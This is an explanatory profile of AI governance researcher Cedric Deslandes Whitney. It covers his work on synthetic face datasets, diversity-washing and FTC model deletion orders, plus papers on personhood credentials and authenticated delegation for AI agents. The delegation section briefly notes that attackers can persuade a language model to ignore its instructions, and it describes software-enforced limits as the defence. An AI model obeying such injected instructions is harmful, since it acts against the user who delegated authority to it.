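# Cedric Deslandes Whitney: career and research on data, consent and the deletion of AI models

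## Career, fellowship and collaborators

Cedric Deslandes Whitney is an AI governance researcher who trained at the University of California, Berkeley's School of Information. He studies what regulators can do about AI models that companies built on data that people never agreed to share, and whether two popular technical remedies solve that problem or hide it. He was one of the first six fellows of Berkeley's AI Policy Hub, a training programme for graduate students.

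The two remedies are synthetic data and machine unlearning. Developers make synthetic data to resemble real records and use it in their place to train or test a model. Machine unlearning is a family of methods that remove or suppress the effect of chosen training data on a model after training. Both look most attractive when compared with the blunter alternative of model deletion, an order that a company destroy both wrongly obtained data and the models trained on it. (Lawyers also call this algorithmic disgorgement or algorithmic destruction.) A developer who never collects real faces has less to fear from such an order, and one who can remove the effect of a few people's records from a trained model may hope to keep the rest of it.

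### From health data to privacy regulation

Before his doctorate, Whitney led partnerships and deployments of federated machine learning at Owkin, a health AI company, according to MINT Research's *Cedric Whitney*, an undated profile that was online in August 2025 and January 2026. In federated learning, several institutions train one model together by sharing updates to the model, while each keeps its records on its own machines. Whitney's dissertation topic was later the limits of tools like this, which are meant to let people use sensitive data without handing it over.

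At Berkeley he held a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. His speaker profile at the International Association of Privacy Professionals, as of September 2024, also lists graduate internships at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and with IBM's AI research team. The MINT profile adds the California Privacy Protection Agency and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group in Washington, but gives no titles or dates for either. The FTC has used model deletion in settlements since 2019, so that internship may be the most relevant to his research, though neither profile describes his duties there.

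He has also spoken about model deletion to the people who would have to carry it out. At AI Governance Global 2023, a conference for privacy and AI compliance staff, he spoke in a session called "America's Next 'Stop Model!': Model Disgorgement & Destruction". A year later, he spoke in a session called "Ripping Out the Machine: The Future of Model Deletion" at the association's Privacy. Security. Risk. conference.

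### The AI Policy Hub

Two University of California research centres founded the AI Policy Hub: the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, through its AI Security Initiative, and CITRIS, a technology research institute, through its Policy Lab. CITRIS announced the launch in March 2022, with a first group of graduate researchers to start that autumn (CITRIS, 2022). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, supported the launch, according to CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub* (2026).

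The AI Policy Hub aimed to teach graduate students who already had a research specialism to turn it into policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *University of California at Berkeley* (2023), fellows got faculty and staff mentors, training sessions, introductions to policymakers and a public symposium at which to present. CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub announces its inaugural cohort* lists five doctoral students (Alexander Asemota, Micah Carroll, Angela Jin, Zoe Kahn and Whitney) and one master's student, Zhouyan Liu, whose surname it spells "Lin".

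All six presented on April 20, 2023. The keynote speakers were the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Pamela Samuelson, according to CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub hosts inaugural research symposium*. Brandie Nonnecke and Jessica Newman co-directed the Hub. Newman described its job as investigating what AI is doing now while looking far enough ahead that policies are not out of date when they take effect.

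The closest public description of Whitney's project there is his IAPP profile, which still listed him in September 2024 as an AI Policy Fellow at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. It describes work on "algorithmic destruction as policy", which covers when, where and how developers delete and retrain AI systems. The work includes machine unlearning, synthetic data and source attribution for language models (tracing an output back to the training material behind it). Two of these three topics became papers. The profile postdates the symposium by more than a year, so it may describe a later stage of the project than he presented in 2023.

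The Hub took in two more cohorts, 18 fellows in all, with 11 faculty advisers. Among the 2024–25 fellows listed in CITRIS Policy Lab's *AI Policy Hub*, one studied how users could set their own privacy thresholds and another studied the use of AI in legal proceedings.

### Collaborators

Whitney's main papers have few authors. He wrote *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024), on the risks of synthetic data, with Justin Norman, also at Berkeley. The paper won a best paper award at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing. He studies unlearning with the lawyers Jevan Hutson, who directs the technology law and policy clinic at the University of Washington, and Jay T. Conrad, a doctoral student at the law school there. In *Forget Me Not?* (2026), they examined how far unlearning can meet the demands of privacy law.

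Whitney worked with Tobin South, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), on two larger collaborations, one on proving that an internet user is human and the other on giving AI agents limited authority. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI co-authored the second, which drew on his earlier work on identifiers for AI systems. Whitney wrote an earlier paper, on city surveillance, with Teresa Naval, Elizabeth Quepons, Simrandeep Singh, Steven Rick and Lilly Irani. A publication index that lists Whitney's work under *Cedric Whitney* also includes a 2024 article in the journal *Big Data & Society*, "Reparations of the horse? Algorithmic reparation and overspecialized remedies".

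Author lists do not show what each person contributed. Whitney is the first of six authors on the surveillance paper and the fifth of eight on the paper about agents. He is one of 32 authors on the paper about proving humanity but is not among the 15 marked as primary, so it would be a mistake to treat that proposal as his.

### Three papers outside his main line

In *HCI Tactics for Politics from Below* (2021), Whitney, Naval and colleagues followed a coalition of San Diego community organisations that demanded a say over "smart city" surveillance technology after officials left them out of the decisions. The researchers argued that human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, can do more for such groups than design and redesign systems.

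*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) starts from a different concern, that websites are losing the ability to tell people from software. It proposes a digital credential that lets someone show a website they are a real person without revealing anything else. An issuer, perhaps a state tax office, first checks that the applicant exists and has not already received a credential from it. The check includes an offline step, such as a passport or a visit in person. The holder keeps the credential on a device. When a website requests it, the device produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the holder has a valid credential without revealing which one. The site receives a pseudonym that works only there, so it can detect the same person signing up twice, limit everyone to, say, three accounts, or keep out somebody it has banned. The issuer and other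 websites cannot trace the holder through the credential, even if they pool their records.

The number of credentials each person can hold matters as much as the cryptography. If there were no limit, one person could still run many fake accounts. If everyone had only one credential, all from the same issuer, that issuer would have a great deal of power over who can take part in online life. Adler and colleagues therefore wanted several issuers, each giving at most one credential to each person, so that a person could hold a few credentials but not thousands.

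The credential proves that a person enrolled, but that person can then let a machine do the typing. Oskar van Deventer of the Dutch research organisation TNO raised this problem on a web standards mailing list within weeks of publication. He wondered whether to limit people to about two uses an hour and ten a day, and how anyone could enforce that. Adler and colleagues had already acknowledged that someone might hand a verified dating profile to a chatbot and run a scam, but wrote that the scam is less likely to work with one profile instead of many. That seems right for frauds that depend on volume, but limiting each person to one profile helps much less when a fraudster needs only one convincing account.

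Stephen Downes, who writes about education technology, objected on more political grounds. He thought the scheme would probably work but would almost certainly be abused, because an office that can check in person that someone is human can go on to check that they are an adult, a citizen or a member of a political party. Nothing in the cryptography prevents this. Adler and colleagues ask for audits, open technical standards and democratic oversight of issuers, so the protection depends on institutions behaving well.

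Later research on the idea has examined users and rules. *Verifying Humanness* (2025) combined a policy analysis with a user study and design sessions involving 27 people, to find out how they would prefer to verify themselves. It lists the European Union's data requirements as "not clearly defined yet" because the EU's digital identity wallets were still in testing. Meanwhile, the problem has grown. Noema's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* describes language models that solve many of the puzzles websites use to screen out bots, and that generate photorealistic identity documents for sites that ask for an upload.

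*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) deals with AI agents that disclose that they are software. An agent that books a holiday needs to access a calendar and spend money, and the airline needs to know whose agent it is and what it may do. South, Marro and colleagues based their solution on two protocols that already run much of the web's login system. OAuth 2.0 lets a calendar app read someone's flight bookings with their permission. OpenID Connect adds proof of the user's identity from a provider such as Google.

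The design uses three tokens, small signed files that a website can check:

- The user's ID token is the one that everyday logins already use.
- The agent's ID token identifies the agent, and can also carry a description of its abilities and known limitations.
- The delegation token is new. The user signs it, and it refers to the other two, sets out what the agent may do, and fixes when the permission expires or how to revoke it.

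A website that receives the third token can check that the agent is acting for a real user and that this user granted it these particular powers. Giving the agent a credit card number and firmly telling it to stay within a budget doesn't provide that assurance, because an attacker may be able to persuade a language model to ignore its instructions.

South and colleagues therefore did not want to rely on plain language to restrict an agent. A user might write that the agent can work in the folders for one project but must stay out of the financial ones. A language model turns the sentence into formal access rules, the user reads and approves them, and ordinary software enforces them. An attacker could still fool the agent, but the software would keep it out of the financial folders. The translation is the weak point, because a user can easily approve a long list of rules without noticing a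 mistake. South and colleagues acknowledged this and left it to future work to determine how reliably models translate such instructions.

They also raised a privacy objection to their own scheme. The identity provider handles every login, so it can follow a person's agents from one service to the next and build a profile of what that person does. Yet five months earlier, South and Whitney had both co-authored a paper that set a basic requirement that the issuer of a credential cannot trace its use. The delegation paper gives up that guarantee by default in exchange for compatibility with systems that already work. It offers ways to recover some of it, such as a different pseudonym for each website or credentials that the holder presents directly without a central provider, but these add complexity or lack the mature software that OpenID Connect has.

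By late 2026 delegation to agents had become an active field. *Provable Authority* (2026) discusses the proposal by South and colleagues alongside payment schemes from large companies. In Google's scheme, a user's authorisation is a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction; OpenAI and Stripe have a checkout standard, and a Visa protocol authenticates agents to merchants. This overlap suggests a shared problem, but it is not evidence that the companies took their designs from South and colleagues. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats authenticated delegation as one approach among several. It also discusses the difficulty of keeping the original limits in force, which grows once agents delegate to other agents. In VERA, a newer system, a user can withdraw a single link in the chain, and a shared agent stays reachable only while another independent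 line of permission to it remains valid.

### Contextual integrity and present work

The delegation paper briefly discusses contextual integrity, the theory that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. These norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, what it is about, and on what terms it is passed on. South and colleagues gave the example of an assistant with separate credentials for work and home, so that a service could refuse when the assistant tried to fill in a personal form from office documents. In this example, the credentials enforce the norm from outside the model. Whitney's later project is about whether the model itself understands the norm at all.

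Whitney's dissertation concerns the limits of privacy-enhancing technologies as tools of governance. It examines when synthetic data and machine unlearning improve privacy and legal compliance in practice, and when they bring new risks. The final chapter is about "alignment stress testing", which means testing whether a model's good behaviour holds under pressure. For example, a model that refuses to pass a patient's diagnosis to an employer may be applying a general norm about medical information, or it may have learned the expected answer from many training examples involving doctors and employers. The two are hard to tell apart until somebody tests the model in a setting unlike its training cases. The question matters for AI agents, which routinely carry information between settings. MINT Research, where Whitney is a research affiliate, calls the chapter his current passion project, but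 its profile of him gives no results.

Whitney has probably finished his doctorate. His byline on the unlearning article in January 2026 reads "PhD, School of Information", while Conrad's reads "PhD Student". The byline does not show when Whitney finished, and no public profile names a post he has taken up since.

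## A facial recognition case study of synthetic data

*Real Risks of Fake Data* grew out of tests of facial recognition systems that Norman, Whitney's co-author, had run using synthetic faces, which exposed problems with the faces themselves. The first half of the paper uses this work as a case study of how synthetic data can make a dataset look representative when it isn't, and the second half covers consent and FTC enforcement. It won one of six best paper awards that year, according to ACM FAccT's *List of accepted papers*. MINT Research describes the paper as being about "metric washing", but the term the paper uses is "diversity-washing".

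### What counts as synthetic

Whitney and Norman sort synthetic data by how closely it depends on records of real people. Generated data is the output of a generative model, such as an image generator that learned from a large set of photographs and can sometimes reproduce one of them. Augmented data is altered real data, such as a blurred photograph. Procedurally created data is made more like a video game character, with a designer adding skin, hair and glasses to a base face. The finished face need not match anyone alive, though the base shapes often come from scans of real people.

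To stand in for real data, synthetic data has to meet three criteria, which Whitney and Norman take from James Jordon and colleagues: utility (it does the job), fidelity (it matches the real world closely enough) and privacy (it protects the people in the original data). Meeting all three at once is hard with faces. A face blurred until nobody could identify it is private, but it is not much use for teaching a system to identify people.

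### The digital lineup

Companies that sell facial recognition often quote accuracy of 97% or more, usually measured on good photographs, but the police may have only a frame from a security camera. In *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023) adapted the police lineup to test how well the technology works on such images.

The researchers started with CASIA-WebFace, a collection of nearly half a million web photographs of 10,575 people, mostly celebrities. For each trial they took a source photograph of one person. The recognition system converted every face into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar faces. The researchers used the embeddings to find the five other people who most resembled the source, and put them in a lineup with a different photograph of the source person. The system succeeded if it rated that photograph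 closer to the source than any of the five decoys. Guessing would succeed one time in six. The researchers then repeated the trial with augmented data, which were progressively worse copies of the source photograph made by lowering the resolution or adding blur, noise and compression.

Even on undegraded images, the two systems tested were much less accurate than the 95% to 99% in earlier reports. FaceNet picked the right person in 73.1% of lineups and ArcFace in 82.7%. Accuracy generally fell further as image quality worsened.

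Much of this drop may come from the choice of decoys. The researchers chose them using each system's own embeddings, so each system was tested against the five people it was most likely to confuse with the source. When they used less similar decoys in a run with synthetic faces, FaceNet's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 94.9%. The earlier figures may well be right for the easier tasks they came from, but a court told that a system is "97% accurate" still needs to know who else was in the comparison.

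In *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, Norman and Farid (2025) reran the test on the full collection. FaceNet stayed at 73.0%, while ArcFace reached 89.5%. They also tried AI tools that turn a head towards the camera and then sharpen the picture. When they applied these to every lineup image, ArcFace fell to 77.8%. It improved only when they restricted the tools to lineups that a separate model predicted would fail, reaching 92.8%. A cleaner-looking face can evidently retain less identifying information, so judging fidelity by eye can be misleading.

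Whitney and Norman also worry that augmented copies inherit any imbalance in the original images, and that an alteration may affect some groups more than others. The first concern is easy to believe for CASIA-WebFace, in which 84.5% of faces are Caucasian according to *DigiFace-1M* (Bae, Hewitt and colleagues, 2022). Whitney and Norman offer a plausible mechanism for the second but do not measure the effect.

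### The fully synthetic set

Web photographs don't let a researcher change one thing at a time, such as adding a mask to the same face. Norman and colleagues therefore used commercial software from Synthesis AI to render 200,000 images of 8,000 invented people. The software lets users choose the age, race, gender, hair, pose and lighting.

In an early trial, the software was asked to randomise race. Most of the faces in the resulting sample were white, although it looked diverse at first glance and had equal numbers of men and women. The software lacked variants for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women. It did not warn the user or check the result against anything like a census. Whitney and Norman give no counts for this sample, so the size of the skew is unknown.

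The set that Norman and colleagues finally tested had a different make-up. Their results, as the share of lineups each system got right, were:

| Faces in the lineup | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Real (CASIA-WebFace) | 73.1% | 82.7% |
| Synthetic, all | 75.5% | 95.6% |
| Synthetic, white (1,659) | 81.0% | 96.6% |
| Synthetic, Black (208) | 76.0% | 96.2% |
| Synthetic, all other groups (5,633) | 74.1% | 95.5% |
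| Synthetic, with face coverings, turned heads and low light | 63.1% | 88.4% |

ArcFace did 13 points better on synthetic faces than on real ones, which is a plain failure of fidelity. Suspecting that its developers had tuned it to clean images, Norman and colleagues adjusted the blur, noise and other defects until overall accuracy matched on the two sets. This corrects the average, but it doesn't establish that synthetic Black faces are as hard to recognise as real ones.

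The comparison by race is also weaker than it looks. If each identity counts as one trial, FaceNet's 76.0% for the 208 Black identities has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the five-point gap from the white figure could be chance. The gap between white faces and "all other groups" is too large to be chance, but "all other groups" combines three-quarters of the sample. ArcFace's near-equal scores are the most open to misuse, because a vendor could advertise them as proof of fairness even though they come from faces that are far easier for ArcFace than real photographs.

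The meaning of race is also unclear for synthetic faces, which don't depict real people. *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic Based Face Recognition* (Huber, 2024) points out that a synthetic face has no self-reported race to check a label against. The label records a setting in the software or an observer's guess.

### FaceSynthetics: 511 scans, 100,000 faces

Whitney and Norman's second example is FaceSynthetics, a Microsoft dataset of 100,000 procedurally generated faces. They write that it is based on scans of 511 people, only 30 of whom were Black men, and that several other groups had even fewer. If the software used every scan equally, each would yield about 196 faces, and the scans of Black men would yield about 5,900 in total. A dataset of a million faces would have ten times as many based on the same 30 men.

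In the Microsoft paper *Fake it till you make it*, Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues (2021) confirm the 511 scans and the 100,000 images. They show ethnicity only in a chart without printed counts, so the figure of 30 was presumably read off it. They fitted a statistical distribution to all 511 face shapes and drew new shapes from it, so each synthetic face's shape blends information from many people, and the images are not 196 copies of each scan. Each face's skin texture, however, comes whole from one of about 200 scans, which works out at some 500 images per texture.

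Whitney and Norman's deeper complaint is that much of the diversity in real faces follows from cultural practice, which a count of features misses. Wood and colleagues drew on 512 hairstyles and 36 items of headwear, including head scarves, and sampled each collection independently to make the faces as different as possible. They acknowledged that this sometimes produces unusual combinations, such as a feminine face with a beard. In life, a head scarf tends to go with other choices about dress and hair, and independent sampling loses those connections even as it produces more combinations.

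In Microsoft's defence, Wood and colleagues built the set to train software that finds the parts of a face, such as the corners of the eyes, and report on their project page that it worked well on real people of varied age and ethnicity. Recognition is more demanding because the system has to tell similar people apart. Bae and colleagues used the same 511 scans for recognition, creating 110,000 identities from 208 skin textures. In their test with 1,200 identities, increasing the number of textures from 50 to 200 raised average accuracy only from 74.8% to 74.9%.

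That result counts against the idea that a small base must severely limit a dataset. It is weaker evidence about who benefits, because it is an average over five standard benchmarks, at least two of which contain mostly white faces. More Black skin textures could have considerably improved recognition of Black faces without changing the average much.

### How strong is the case for diversity-washing?

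Whitney and Norman define diversity-washing as appearing to answer valid criticism of a dataset's make-up, but only superficially. They argue, roughly, that when critics object that a dataset leaves people out, a developer can add synthetic members of the missing groups to make the totals look right, but that the new faces reflect the scans, settings and assumptions of whoever made the tool. The system may therefore still fail the people it failed before, even as the improved totals make the system easier to sell, including to the police. Toh and Park (2025), in an article also called *Fake It Till You Make It*, likewise challenge the idea that synthetic data is a risk-free cure for algorithmic bias.

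The case study shows that this can happen, but not how often, since it covers one request to one company's software. The researchers also noticed the problem in this case. A fair assessment would compare synthetic data with the real datasets that developers would otherwise use, which can also be badly skewed.

A later paper, *SynthFaces* (Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring the problem. It used Flux.2, an image generator, to generate 1,000 faces from a generic prompt and another 1,000 from prompts that cycled through demographic descriptions. The second batch was far more even in age, race and gender, with its distance from a perfectly even spread falling from 0.891 to 0.101. But the faces were also more alike, which checking only the labels would not reveal. The average distance from each face to its nearest neighbour fell from 0.257 to 0.201.

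Karpukhin and colleagues avoided most of this with a model that directly generates new identities of a chosen race, age and gender. It scored 0.037 for balance and 0.751 for variety. Lookalikes were still concentrated in groups that were rare in the real photographs used to build the model, and the researchers had to filter them out. They also warn that images of these groups may still be less varied or lower in quality.

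Their synthetic faces did seem to reduce bias. They trained one recognition system on 500,000 of them and others on two other synthetic sets, Vec2Face and HyperFace. They set each system to accept 0.1% of false matches, then counted the true matches it missed in each racial group. Across five benchmarks, the worst-off group's miss rate averaged 1.10 times the overall rate, compared with 1.53 times for Vec2Face and 1.28 times for HyperFace.

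This is encouraging, but the new system was less accurate overall, and a system can look fairer on a ratio like this by missing more matches for everyone. It also used a larger network and more images than the Vec2Face system, so balance may not explain the whole difference. On a separate test set with equal numbers from each group, all three were close to parity, at 1.01, 1.06 and 1.10.

*Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026), by contrast, reports that adding synthetic low-resolution faces to the training data improved accuracy but did not systematically narrow the gaps between African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian subjects. At every resolution, false matches were most common for African faces and least common for Caucasian ones. The synthetic images were meant to address poor picture quality, while Karpukhin and colleagues aimed for demographic balance from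 the start. On this evidence, developers can narrow racial gaps with synthetic faces if they design for it, but better accuracy does not necessarily make a system fairer.

There is less evidence on testing, which was Norman's original purpose. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review of synthetic face datasets, favours using them for training but calls for more research on sets for evaluation, including ones that measure demographic bias. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, 2023) is a good existing example. It collected 555,000 human judgements of what synthetic faces looked like before relying on their labels, then used the faces to test three public recognition models. The tests exposed bias in all three, which made the fewest errors on white faces.

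### Data made by the communities concerned

Lower error rates would answer only part of Whitney and Norman's objection, because they also object to who makes the decisions. When a company generates synthetic faces for a group missing from its data, it decides what members of that group look like without asking any of them. Those people may strongly oppose making police cameras more accurate.

They propose "participatory synthetic data", which the groups concerned would create for their own purposes. They point to Indigenous Data Sovereignty, a movement in which Indigenous peoples have resisted categories that outsiders impose on them. They also see a commercial motive, since large companies may want synthetic data from a source they can trust as machine-made material fills the web.

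A community could correct some of the failures in the case study. Its members would notice missing women or implausible hair, and they could decide to contribute 300 scans instead of 30. But Whitney and Norman present this as a direction for research and do not test a dataset made this way. They leave open who would speak for a group whose members disagree, and who would pay for the work. They also cite research in which the profit motive and fears of exploitation kept commercial AI labs from using participatory methods. Critics they cite describe some consultation as "participation-washing". A company that invites a few people to approve its synthetic faces, while keeping control of the software and the sales, would fit that description. The proposal therefore depends on a community having the power to refuse, and Whitney and Norman do not say how it would get that power.

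## Deleting models built on wrongly obtained data

People in the United States have few formal ways to refuse a use of their data. The country has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and the main protection is the rule that a company must not mislead people about what it does with their information. The second half of *Real Risks of Fake Data* is about how synthetic data could weaken that protection.

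The rule comes from section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. As Whitney and Norman explain, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. Privacy cases nearly always end in a settlement, in which the company accepts an order without a trial. Some of these orders now include model deletion, because a company that had to delete only the data would keep the models it built with it.

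### Everalbum

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. In February 2017 it added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them and let users label people by name. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), by the law scholar Christina Lee, uses the FTC's complaint and order to describe what followed. Everalbum used the images and labels to develop its own facial recognition technology. From July 2018 its website told users that having the feature on meant they agreed to the company's use of their face data. But the feature was on by default, and until April 2019 only users in Texas, Illinois, Washington State and the European Union could turn it off.

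The FTC called this deception. Its order, which became final in May 2021, made Everalbum delete the face embeddings of every user who had not expressly consented. The company also had to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the app's users. It had ninety days to do so, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Under that wording, Everalbum could have kept a user's face data if the user consented late, but not the model it had already trained.

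Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed the order as "an important course correction". In 2019 the agency had fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without parental consent, but let it keep the algorithm trained on that data. Whitney and Norman similarly argue that deletion can deter a large company that could absorb a fine, because losing a model may mean losing the product.

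### The record of enforcement

*The Deletion Remedy*, by the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025), lists ten FTC orders of this kind up to January 2025. The first, in 2019, was against Cambridge Analytica, which had collected information on more than 50 million Facebook users. The company had shut down before the FTC filed its complaint, so the order probably had very little effect on it. The other nine were against Everalbum, Weight Watchers (over a children's diet app), Edmodo, Ring, Rite Aid, X-Mode, Avast, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics. Lee's list adds the telehealth company Cerebral, which brings the total to at least eleven.

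Whitney and Norman's list includes Clearview AI, which scraped faces from social networks to build a search tool for the police. Neither Wilf-Townsend nor Lee records an FTC deletion order against Clearview, so its inclusion looks like a mistake. Clearview has faced lawsuits and fines, but not from the FTC.

The FTC has not always used the remedy when it could. In 2023 it charged Amazon with unlawfully keeping children's Alexa recordings and using them to improve speech recognition. The order stopped Amazon from using deleted recordings in future models but did not require it to delete existing models. Ring's order the same year excused any deletion that was "technically infeasible", a generous exception because Ring's own engineers will judge feasibility.

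Both lists stop in early 2025, and since then the FTC has seemed less willing to order deletion. In late March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014, contrary to its privacy policy. The FTC barred OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting their privacy policies. On the day of the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. He added that all options remained available.

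Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted about three million photos and the facial recognition models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, so this was apparently not an ordered deletion like Everalbum's. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reported that some Democrats had complained that the settlement did not go far enough. The deletion came twelve years after Clarifai obtained the photos, and by then the company had presumably already gained most of the benefit it would get from them.

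The FTC still orders companies to delete data. In June 2026 it gave final approval to an order against Illuminate Education, a school software company, after a breach that exposed the records of more than 10 million students (Alston & Bird, 2026). The company must delete data it doesn't need (Mealey's, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*, 2026), which is a much milder requirement than deleting a trained model.

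Other countries have taken up the idea. In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay to destroy a model that estimated how likely people were to run short of money. Alipay had built it with data that KakaoPay, a Korean payment service, had transferred without its users' proper consent.

### Consent circumvention

According to Whitney and Norman, the FTC has mostly secured the deletion of models by showing that a company obtained the training data without proper consent. They argue that synthetic data makes such cases harder to bring, because it hides or removes the link between a model and the people whose data went into it. They call this consent circumvention, and it can happen without bad intentions on the developer's part.

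How far the argument holds depends on how the developer made the data. Suppose a company takes a million of its users' photographs without permission and trains an image generator on them. It uses the generator's output to train a facial recognition model, then deletes the photographs. The company can truthfully say that the recognition model was never trained on a real face. An investigator would have to trace the recognition model to the generator, and the generator to the photographs.

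The law may cover this case better than Whitney and Norman suggest. Cambridge Analytica had to delete any work product that "originated, in whole or in part, from" the data it had taken, and a recognition model trained on the generator's output would seem to fit that description. The Everalbum wording is narrower, though a lawyer could make the same argument. The FTC's main difficulty in this example is proof.

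Procedurally created faces are harder for the FTC to deal with. If the people whose scans underlie the software agreed to that use, and no finished face belongs to a real person, there may be no deceived consumer. But then it is also harder to say that the developer has circumvented anything. Whitney and Norman support synthetic data made from properly consented material. They worry that consent to a face scan is often ambiguous, since someone who sat for one may not have expected to help build a police tool. That is plausible, but they don't report what the people scanned for the Synthesis AI software had agreed to.

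The people a facial recognition system misidentifies are often not in its training data and were never asked for consent. When the FTC makes a company delete a model because of how it got its data, the deletion also protects them. If the company trains on properly licensed synthetic faces instead, it obeys every consent rule and they lose this accidental protection. This seems the strongest part of the argument, but it is still a prediction, since Whitney and Norman name no investigation that has failed because a company used synthetic data.

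Whitney and Norman make a stronger case about the practical obstacles. To carry out a deletion order, a company has to know which data it obtained wrongly and which models it trained on them, but many companies keep poor records. Synthetic data adds more versions to track. One face dataset may exist in several resolutions, with different kinds of blur, and with real and invented people mixed in different proportions. Whitney and Norman recommend documenting where data came from at each stage and collecting less of it.

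Even with good records, someone has to check that the company deleted the right things. A regulator can inspect a server, but it can't easily prove that no copy exists elsewhere, so it has to rely heavily on the company's word. Wilf-Townsend points out that the problem is worse when a developer has already published a model for anyone to download. A court can order the developer to delete its own copy, but the order will not normally bind the thousands of other people who have copies.

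### Rite Aid and harmful use

If the FTC can't show deception, it can still try to show unfairness. The main example is its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which bought facial recognition technology from two vendors to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. Staff built a database of suspects, and the system alerted them when a customer's face seemed to match.

Lee describes some of the results the FTC alleged. One stored image set off alerts in California, Michigan and New York within 24 hours. Staff stopped a Black woman after the system matched her to an entry described as "a white lady with blonde hair", and an employee stopped and searched a child after another false match. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it and did not track its mistakes. The February 2024 order banned the company from using facial recognition for five years. The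 company also had to delete the photos and videos it had collected and any models derived from them, and tell anyone it had shared the images with to do the same.

Whitney and Norman write that Rite Aid's system was trained on footage from its stores without customers' consent. They suggest that a deception case could have stopped the system during training, and that using synthetic data would have prevented such a case. Lee's reading of the complaint does not support this account. The technology came from outside vendors, and the FTC did not directly allege that Rite Aid had collected images illegally. The case would probably have had the same outcome if the vendors had trained their software entirely on synthetic faces.

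Rite Aid is therefore a reassuring but limited precedent. The company's failures were extreme, and it had also allegedly broken an earlier FTC order on data security. Because it settled, no court decided how bad a system has to be before using it is unfair. An unfairness case of this kind also generally begins once a system is in use, whereas a deception case can in principle begin before deployment.

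Lee uses the case to argue that model deletion has become two remedies, one for models built on unlawfully obtained data, regardless of what they do, and one for models whose use causes harm, regardless of what they were trained on. Rite Aid's order combined them awkwardly. The FTC objected to how the company used the system, but the order tied deletion to the images, so the vendors' software that produced the false matches may well have survived. The five-year ban probably helped shoppers more than the deletion did.

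For harmful use, Lee prefers the approach of product recalls. The law professor Margot Kaminski, who reviewed Lee's and Wilf-Townsend's articles for Jotwell, explains that a recall depends on a pattern of hazard and needs no proof of wrongdoing. It can start with a warning label or a repair before a regulator takes the product off the market. This would help with the problem Whitney and Norman raise, because a regulator could recall a system that keeps misidentifying Black customers without finding anyone whose data the developer misused. The EU's AI Act already provides for recall and withdrawal.

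Supply chains complicate both remedies. One company may collect the data, another train a general model, a third adapt it and a fourth sell the finished product. Deleting the general model could ruin businesses that had nothing to do with the original wrong, while the company that committed it loses little. OkCupid, for example, broke the promise to its users, but Clarifai had the models, so OkCupid lost nothing it was using when they disappeared. Synthetic data adds more links to the chain, since a developer may buy faces from a software company that bought its scans from someone else.

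### Proportion and legal authority

Wilf-Townsend objects that the orders can be disproportionate because they cover models built "in whole or in part" on unlawful data. He calls this approach a "no bad bytes" rule. He calculates that Shakespeare's complete works would make up about 0.000009% of the text on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If OpenAI had used them, or even a single 500-word blog post, unlawfully, the rule would still require deleting the whole model.

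For this reason he rejects the name "algorithmic disgorgement". Disgorgement takes away the profit a wrongdoer made from the wrong, which a court must at least reasonably estimate. Model deletion involves no such estimate. Everalbum's model probably owed most of its value to its users' photos, so deleting it took away about as much as disgorgement would have. With a large language model, the two amounts could be very different.

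The name also matters for the FTC's authority. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the section of the FTC Act under which the agency seeks injunctions does not allow it to recover money for past wrongs. If model deletion were disgorgement, a company could argue that the ruling forbids it. Wilf-Townsend thinks deletion is still allowed because it involves no payment and prevents future use of the model, though no court had ruled on the question when he wrote. His view seems right, but a court deciding on an injunction has to weigh the interests of both sides and the public, so a company could still argue that deletion is excessive.

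Some supporters want the remedy to be severe. Jevan Hutson and Ben Winters argued for "strict and punitive enforcement" in *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (2024). Hutson later co-wrote work on unlearning with Whitney, who spoke at a conference session of nearly the same name as the 2024 article but did not write the article. A severe remedy is easier to defend when only a public agency can ask for it. Private litigants now seek model deletion too. The New York Times has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models that include its articles. A plaintiff with a small claim could threaten a company's main asset and demand a settlement far larger than any harm done.

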